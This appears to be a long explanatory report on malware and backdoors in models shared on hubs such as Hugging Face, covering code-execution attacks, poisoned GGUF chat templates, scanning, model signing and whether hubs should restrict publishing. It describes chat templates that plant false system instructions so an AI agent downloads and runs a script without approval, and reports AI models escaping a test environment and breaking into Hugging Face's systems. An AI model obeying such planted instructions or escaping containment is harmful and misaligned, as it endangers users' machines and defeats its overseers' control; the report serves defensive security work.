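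The repository had three ways to run harmful code: Python files that ran if the user allowed remote code, two malicious pickle files, and an exploit in the template for formatting conversations. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files but has no effect on the Python files. The code collected passwords, access keys and details of the machine, and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. To a network administrator, the upload would look much like normal traffic to a well-known site.

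The uploaded code first stole data from the agent's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run sent the agent's access key, database password and a list of its tasks to Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. It contained no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Two of the 13 were finished fake models, nine were broken test files, and two were for storing stolen data. Researchers could therefore count this episode as one attack, two malicious models or 13 malicious repositories.

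### Five repositories among 3.27 million

Two days later, Root0ne's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious repositories, all holding language models in GGUF, a format for running models on a home computer. Faisal describes two separate campaigns.

In the larger case, an account named Mir2k published two "uncensored" models with an 11.47 MB Windows program attached after the last of the weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the hidden program did nothing. Mir2k then edited the models' chat templates, which prepare the text of each conversation before the model reads it, so that the model began every reply with a command. If a user copied the command into Windows, it would unpack and start the hidden program. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) stresses that chatting with the model was not enough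 to infect the computer.

The program could take saved passwords, record keystrokes, use the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a model aimed at people who let an AI agent control their computer. When a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the chat template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with enough access might do so without requesting approval.

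Zhao and colleagues listed GGUF among the formats with no known way to inject code. These attacks are consistent with that, since opening the file still doesn't run the attacker's code. They depend on a person or an AI agent following an instruction. A Breakout agent produces button presses instead of text and has no chat template, so an attacker could not use this method on someone who only wants to watch it play.

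The five repositories had 2,428 downloads when Root0ne published the findings on 27 November, and 2,807 a day or two later.

### Why the two rates are not comparable

Root0ne's count gives a rate of

5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million.

MalHug's rate in the same units is 129 per million, 84 times as high. This difference doesn't show that Hugging Face became 84 times safer in a little over two years.

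| | MalHug | Root0ne's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | Those public in July 2024 | Those public on 26 November 2026 |
| Repositories | 705,991 | 3,273,389 |
| Malicious repositories | 91 | 5 |
| Formats of the malicious files | Pickle and Keras | GGUF |
| Main signs of an attack | Harmful Python code | Hidden data after the weights, altered chat templates |

The two searches looked for different things. The scanner Root0ne released checks GGUF files for hidden data and suspicious chat templates. Only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF models. If the scan could find attacks only in those, the fair rate is 5 ÷ 226,310, or about 22 per million. MalHug looked for harmful code in pickle and Keras files and would not have detected a poisoned chat template.

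Some evidence suggests that Root0ne's total is too low. A copy of the fake Qwen2 repository was still public when Antipov reported on it at the end of October. If it was still there on 26 November, the scan missed it.

Removals affect the totals as well. A scan finds only what is on the hub that day, so the expected count is

N = uploads per day × average number of days before removal.

A scan counts only the malicious repositories that are online when it runs, so a lower count can come from fewer attacks or from faster removal. If attackers uploaded 500 malicious repositories a year and Hugging Face removed them after an average of 3.65 days, a scan would find about (500 ÷ 365) × 3.65 = 5. If they stayed online for an average of eight months, as the two models that ReversingLabs found did, the scan would find about 333. Root0ne's total excludes the AI agent's 13 repositories, which were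 gone two days before its scan, and the fake Privacy Filter, which was gone more than six months before.

The number of malicious repositories a scan finds can change within a few days. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a campaign that peaked on 29 and 30 November, in which attackers created at least 201 model repositories. Some were empty, and others were fake pages that helped lead people to malware elsewhere. A scan that week could have found 5 malicious repositories or more than 200, depending on the day and on whether a misleading page counts as a malicious model.

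Neither rate measures a user's chance of downloading something harmful, because people don't pick repositories at random and attackers try to attract as many downloads as possible. The risk is probably well below average for someone who always downloads from the same established publisher, and above average for someone who searches for uncensored copies of the newest models.

### How people end up with the wrong model

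The simplest trick is to publish a fake model under a familiar name from an unfamiliar account. OpenAI's model was at openai/privacy-filter and the fake was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The account name sounded plausible because "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software. According to 黃's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, Mir2k used the names of unreleased models. Anyone who searched for such a model before its release would find only the fake.

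Copying the description takes a few seconds and makes the rest of the page convincing. An attacker would hardly need to do this for reinforcement learning agents, because the publishing software generates nearly the same description for everyone.

Inflated popularity is harder for users to spot. Almost all the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 considered popularity a useful sign when choosing a model. The attackers behind the fake game-cheat pages exploited the same habit by having their GitHub accounts give one another about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository. Likes and stars are easy to fake when one person controls the accounts, but a long history of changes and discussion would take more work.

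An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. If an organisation abandons a name on a hub, someone else may be able to register it, and old tutorials and programs will then fetch the newcomer's files. Zhao and colleagues mention this method, known as AI jacking. They also mention leaked access tokens, which let a stranger upload files as the real owner, and cite a 2023 report of more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens. Checking the account name doesn't protect against either method. None of the 2026 attacks above is known to have used them.

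### Malware that only uses the hub for storage

Some reports of malware on Hugging Face have little to do with models. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app for Android phones that, once installed, downloaded its malicious code from a Hugging Face repository. The criminals changed the repository more than 6,000 times in less than a month, and opened a new one as soon as the first was taken down.

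*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package that worked in a similar way and also stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. Such cases count as crimes involving the hub, but they do not make downloading a Breakout agent riskier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face's own computers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that they got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, one made a processing machine reveal its own files, including secrets, and the other made it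 run the attackers' code. The attackers then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems between about 9 and 13 July.

On 21 July OpenAI stated that its own AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. They had escaped from OpenAI's research environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was in five datasets, which held solutions to the kind of challenges OpenAI was testing them on.

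Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public models, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same about its wider software supply chain. An intruder who could change the official Breakout agent would reach even careful users who had checked the account name. The intruders had credentials for several internal systems, but it is not clear how close they came to being able to change public models.

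Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so the open distribution that had exposed the company also helped it analyse the attack.

Hubs also host applications, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, that let visitors try a model in a web browser. Security researchers examined more than 970,000 public applications on three platforms. They found thousands that leaked passwords or keys, hundreds with flaws that would let a visitor run code, and tens that gave an attacker hidden access. People who try an agent in a hosted application don't have to open its files on their own computers, but they trust the application with whatever they type or upload.

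### Attacks on reinforcement learning users

None of the attacks above is known to have targeted people who download reinforcement learning agents, and none involved a backdoor in a policy's weights. Attackers who posed as the publisher of a particular model nearly always chose a language model. Language models have far more users, and many run on servers whose graphics processors are worth hijacking.

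This is weak evidence that shared agents are safe, because there are few of them. If Hugging Face has about 33,000 agents, roughly four would be malicious at MalHug's rate. At Root0ne's rate, the expected number is 0.05, so there would most likely be none.

The searches were also poorly suited to finding attacks in agents. The file types Zhao and colleagues list as counted do not include the zip archives of Stable-Baselines3. Zhou's demonstration agent for Lunar Lander contained pickle data hidden inside such an archive and passed Hugging Face's scanner. Neither search looked for policy backdoors, so both would count a Breakout agent as clean even if it stopped playing whenever a white square appeared.

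## What hubs can check, and what the checks cost in openness

Publishers can upload a Breakout agent to Hugging Face without prior approval. The hub uses software to check the files afterwards, and it lets publishers sign their work. Other hubs go further and restrict who may publish.

### Scanning uploads

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Each file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, which can take a few minutes to appear. A file with no badge may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. If a scan flags any file as unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

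Several tools do the scanning:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for ordinary malware. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older page, lists pickle exploits as a gap in its coverage, but Cisco has since announced that ClamAV can detect risky loading code in common model formats.
- The pickle import scan reads a file's instructions without carrying them out. It lists the outside code that the file calls on and highlights anything suspicious. The note "No problematic imports detected" beside nsanghi's Breakout agent is this kind of result.
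- Guardian, made by the security company Protect AI, covers pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. The partnership began in October 2024, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the company's own count of its work.
- JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file. Hugging Face explains that such code is not always malicious, so a tool that flagged all of it would raise too many false alarms.
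- TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys that publishers have uploaded by mistake.

Hugging Face warns that its import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for checking what they load. Researchers keep finding harmful files that the scanners miss.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless models they used to test their restricted loader. ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed 9 of the malicious models (10.7%) and flagged 16 of the harmless ones (6.3%). The paper reports no false alarms for ModelScan in one sentence but lists 16 in its results table. ModelTracer, which monitors what a model does while it loads, raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious models. Both tools check models against a list of known dangerous actions, and no such list is complete.

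As with the activation monitor for policies, most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. At MalHug's rate of one malicious model in 4,800 for pickle-based formats, a million models would include about 208 malicious ones. A scanner with ModelScan's error rates would catch about 186 of them and also flag about 63,500 harmless models, so about one alarm in 340 would be real. The true ratio could be quite different, since the harmless test models came from only 16 libraries. In practice, Hugging Face's scanner has marked some imports as suspicious in a harmless language model with over a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to clear it.

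Scanning does little to reduce openness, because anyone can still publish, and Hugging Face and its partners pay for the computing. It burdens honest publishers whose models carry a warning, and users who have to decide whether to believe it.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only hub it analysed with active, documented scanning. TensorFlow Hub relied on controlled file formats, and PyTorch Hub left protection entirely to the user. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning on ModelScope or OpenCSG, and none of the five platforms they studied ran custom model code in a full sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach.

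None of these scanners tests how a policy plays, so a backdoor in a Breakout agent's weights would not affect its badge.

### How a signature works

Signing deals with a different problem, which is whether the file a user receives is the one the publisher released. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers all of a model's files at once. For a Breakout agent, it would work like this:

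1. The publisher's program computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It uses the publisher's private key, a secret number, to compute a signature from the manifest.
4. The publisher uploads the signature with the model.
5. The user's program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
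6. It then uses the publisher's public key, which anyone may know, to check that the signature belongs to that manifest.

RSA, a widely used signing method, lets anyone with the public key check a signature that only the private key can make. Suppose the manifest's hash is the number 4, the private key is 7, and the public key consists of 3 and 33. The publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The user raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid.

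If an attacker swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. With numbers this small, the attacker could find a valid new signature (14) by trying every possibility. Real RSA keys are usually 2,048 or 4,096 bits long, which makes that search infeasible.

The user still has to know whose public key it is. An impostor can make a pair of keys, sign a harmful agent and supply the public key, and the check will succeed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes one solution. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that ties a signature to an online identity and expires soon after the publisher signs. It also records the signature in a public log, so a company can notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name.

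Hugging Face offers an older method, signed commits. A commit is a recorded change to a repository. Its author label is only text, so anybody can label their own commit as the work of Elon Musk, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out. To prove authorship, a publisher creates a key pair, adds the public key to their Hugging Face account and signs each commit with the private key. The hub marks the commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. A commit without a signature has no mark.

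### Who signs, and who checks

Publishers signed very few of their commits to Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined repositories with at least five commits and found that publishers had signed about 1,240 of that year's 2.02 million commits. Hugging Face could verify only 296 of those signatures, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers couldn't determine why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys and declined to provide access to them.

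Maven Central, the main public registry for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Most of the others failed because the public key had expired or nobody could find it. Requiring signatures can therefore get nearly all files signed, but it doesn't ensure that users can verify the signatures.

Automatic signing would remove most of the work of signing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data science platform, in which the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, checks the signature and displays the result, with no extra work for the publisher. However, someone who had taken over a publisher's account could also upload a model and get a valid signature.

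NVIDIA already signs the models on its commercial hub, NGC. To check one, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a verification command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature at download is still a manual step, and users in a hurry will presumably skip it.

A valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. Hugging Face acknowledges this about signed commits. The uploader called star23 could have signed all ten malicious models on that account. An honest publisher who trained a Breakout agent with a tampered library would unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

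The signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed. Many people run quantised language models, whose weights have been stored in fewer bits to save memory, often by someone other than the original publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of these models. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file, partly because the format has no place to record the software environment. The missing information was the main obstacle, since Liu and Tsai reproduced 7 of 8 files exactly from four repositories after working out two missing settings.

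If somebody converts a Breakout agent from pickle to safetensors, the original signature does not cover the new file. A user can still check the conversion by comparing the two sets of weights, because a straight conversion leaves them unchanged. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the original weights.

### How much one account can change

A signature or account name is reliable evidence of who published a model only if the publisher still controls the account. Jiang and colleagues use the term "maintainer's reach" for the number of repositories a person can alter. On Hugging Face, a few people could each alter hundreds of models.

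Concentration makes the worst case much worse, even if the average risk stays the same. Suppose a hub has 1,000 accounts and 10,000 models, each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and only one account can change each model. On average, thieves gain control of 100 models a year, however the models are distributed. If every account has 10 models, they gain them in small batches. If 990 accounts have one model each and the other 10 have 901 each, the chance of losing at least one of the large accounts is

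1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

and that one theft exposes 901 models. Attackers also choose their targets, so the large accounts probably face more than their share of attempts.

Jiang and colleagues had expected model hubs to be less concentrated than npm, the JavaScript registry, because a model costs more to make than most software packages, but they did not compare the two directly. For a pretrained agent that plays Breakout, the most important account is sb3, because it controls the whole official collection on Hugging Face.

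Hugging Face's documentation now lists two-factor login, which makes a stolen password less useful, and "resource groups" for controlling access within an organisation. These measures require a little effort from publishers but don't stop anyone from publishing.

### Security on open, gated and commercial hubs

On an open hub, someone who steals an account can change its models at once. On a gated hub that reviews updates, as TensorFlow Hub did, the thief also has to get the change past a reviewer. A commercial hub has fewer publishers to impersonate or hack, but each employee may have access to a great deal. Jiang and colleagues warn that a dishonest insider could plant a backdoor in a model on any of the three types of hub. They add that many open hubs don't properly check that the file a user downloads is the one the publisher uploaded, which would make tampering by an employee hard to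 notice.

Hugging Face tries to identify some publishers without restricting the rest. An organisation can submit its web domain, and once staff confirm ownership, a verified badge appears beside the organisation's name. The badge makes it harder to pose as a well-known company and gives users somebody to hold liable for a malicious model. The badge is optional, and in 2022 many organisations had not applied for one. Siddiq and colleagues stress that it confirms identity and is not a security audit.

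Jiang and colleagues conclude that gated and commercial hubs avoid many of an open hub's risks. This is reasonable, but they couldn't test it because the restrictions that protect those hubs also kept them from studying the security features in practice. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer vision software whose maintainers review every contribution, provides a little evidence. Siddiq and colleagues' code checker still flagged risky patterns in 2 of its 16 repositories, so human review evidently doesn't remove all such patterns. However, the patterns are often harmless, and 16 repositories are too few for a useful comparison with Hugging Face.

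### Whether hubs should restrict publishing

Siddiq and colleagues recommend that hubs go beyond warnings by adding stricter checks at upload, mandatory proof of where a model came from, and default sandboxes for custom code. Participants at an industry meeting in September 2024 had similar worries. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one of them described two open problems, confirming a model's claimed author and keeping backdoored models out of repositories.

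The attacks of 2026 support the case for restriction. The fake Privacy Filter and the Qwen2 imitations came from accounts with no established reputation, and a reviewer would probably have rejected an upload that was presented as a language model but contained no model. Maven Central also shows that a registry can set requirements for publishers and still be very large. It had nearly 500,000 packages in the 2024 study of signatures.

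Jiang and colleagues describe the security advantages of gating and also give the main argument against it, which is that fewer contributors mean less innovation. *Position*, a paper on the risks of open models, acknowledges that these models help people who lack the expertise or computing power to build their own.

Open hubs now lead gated hubs in size by more than they did in 2022, when Hugging Face was the only open hub in the comparison. ModelScope and OpenCSG, which both accept public uploads, had more than 260,000 repositories between them when Siddiq and colleagues counted. Kellas and colleagues put PyTorch Hub and TensorFlow Hub at fewer than 500 models each in 2025, although TensorFlow Hub had been larger three years earlier. The ONNX Model Zoo, another gated collection, had closed and its models had moved to an archive on Hugging Face. Many repositories on the open hubs may be copies,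 but the gap is too large for copies to explain much of it.

Open hubs also let outsiders check models. Both Zhao and colleagues and Root0ne could search Hugging Face for malware because the files were public. If only a few companies could publish, users would depend on those companies both to make the models and to report their flaws. NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face makes this a practical concern.

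Much of the disagreement depends on what a reviewer can detect. Reviewers are good at spotting a copied description, a missing model or a script that installs other software, which are the attacks researchers have found on public hubs. They can do little about a backdoor in a policy's weights, because a reviewer running test games would be no more likely than a user to find the trigger. Restricting publication could still discourage such attacks by attaching a real name to each agent, but only if somebody eventually discovered the backdoor.

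Restricting publication would mainly burden people without an institution behind them. A student with a good home-trained agent would have to wait for a review or find an organisation willing to publish it. At Hugging Face's rate of growth, reviewing everything would take dozens of full-time staff. *Position* explores a less restrictive option, using Sigstore to make the origin of open models transparent. Anyone could still publish, and users could refuse models from people they didn't recognise. This would help against impostors, but a signature can't show whether a newcomer is honest.

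### Matching the controls to the attacks

The table covers the hubs' controls and the precautions users can take. A "fake copy" is a harmful model that imitates a known model but comes from a different account.

| Control | Harmful code in the files | Fake copy | Stolen publisher account | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning by the hub | Catches much of it | Only if it contains code the scanner recognises | Only if the thief adds code the scanner recognises | No |
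| Checking a signature | No | Yes, if the user knows whose signature to expect | Only if the thief cannot sign as the publisher | Only if someone else altered the signed weights |
| Review before publication | Catches obvious cases | Usually | Only if updates also need approval | Rarely |
| Known publisher | Makes it less likely | Yes | No | Makes it less likely |
| Pinned version | No | No | Yes, if the version is older than the theft | Only if someone adds it in a later version |
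| Weights-only file | Yes, barring flaws in the loader | Blocks its code | Blocks the thief's code | No |
| Isolated machine | Limits the damage | Limits damage from its code | Limits damage from the thief's code | No |
| Own evaluation | No | Only if it plays badly | Only if the new agent plays badly | Only if the trigger appears |

Someone who wants the official Breakout agent can check that the download command names the known publisher, sb3, and pin the version so that later changes to the repository don't reach them without warning.

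The weights-only file is harder to get because a Stable-Baselines3 archive usually stores some of its settings as pickle data. The user can open the archive once on an isolated machine, such as a virtual computer with no saved passwords or internet connection, and save the weights there as safetensors. Their everyday computer can then build a standard network with its own copy of the library and load the weights into it. Harmful code in the archive could alter the weights during the conversion, but it could not run on the everyday computer.

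The last precaution is to run the agent for about 100 games and compare its average score with the advertised one, which would expose a broken or badly mislabelled agent. Many hobbyists will probably skip the conversion, since it needs some programming skill, and run the agent on the isolated machine instead.

A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger would get through all five precautions. In a home game of Breakout, it could make the player lose a few lives, which hardly justifies more testing. The same precautions would also miss a backdoor in a policy for a warehouse robot, where it could do much more harm.
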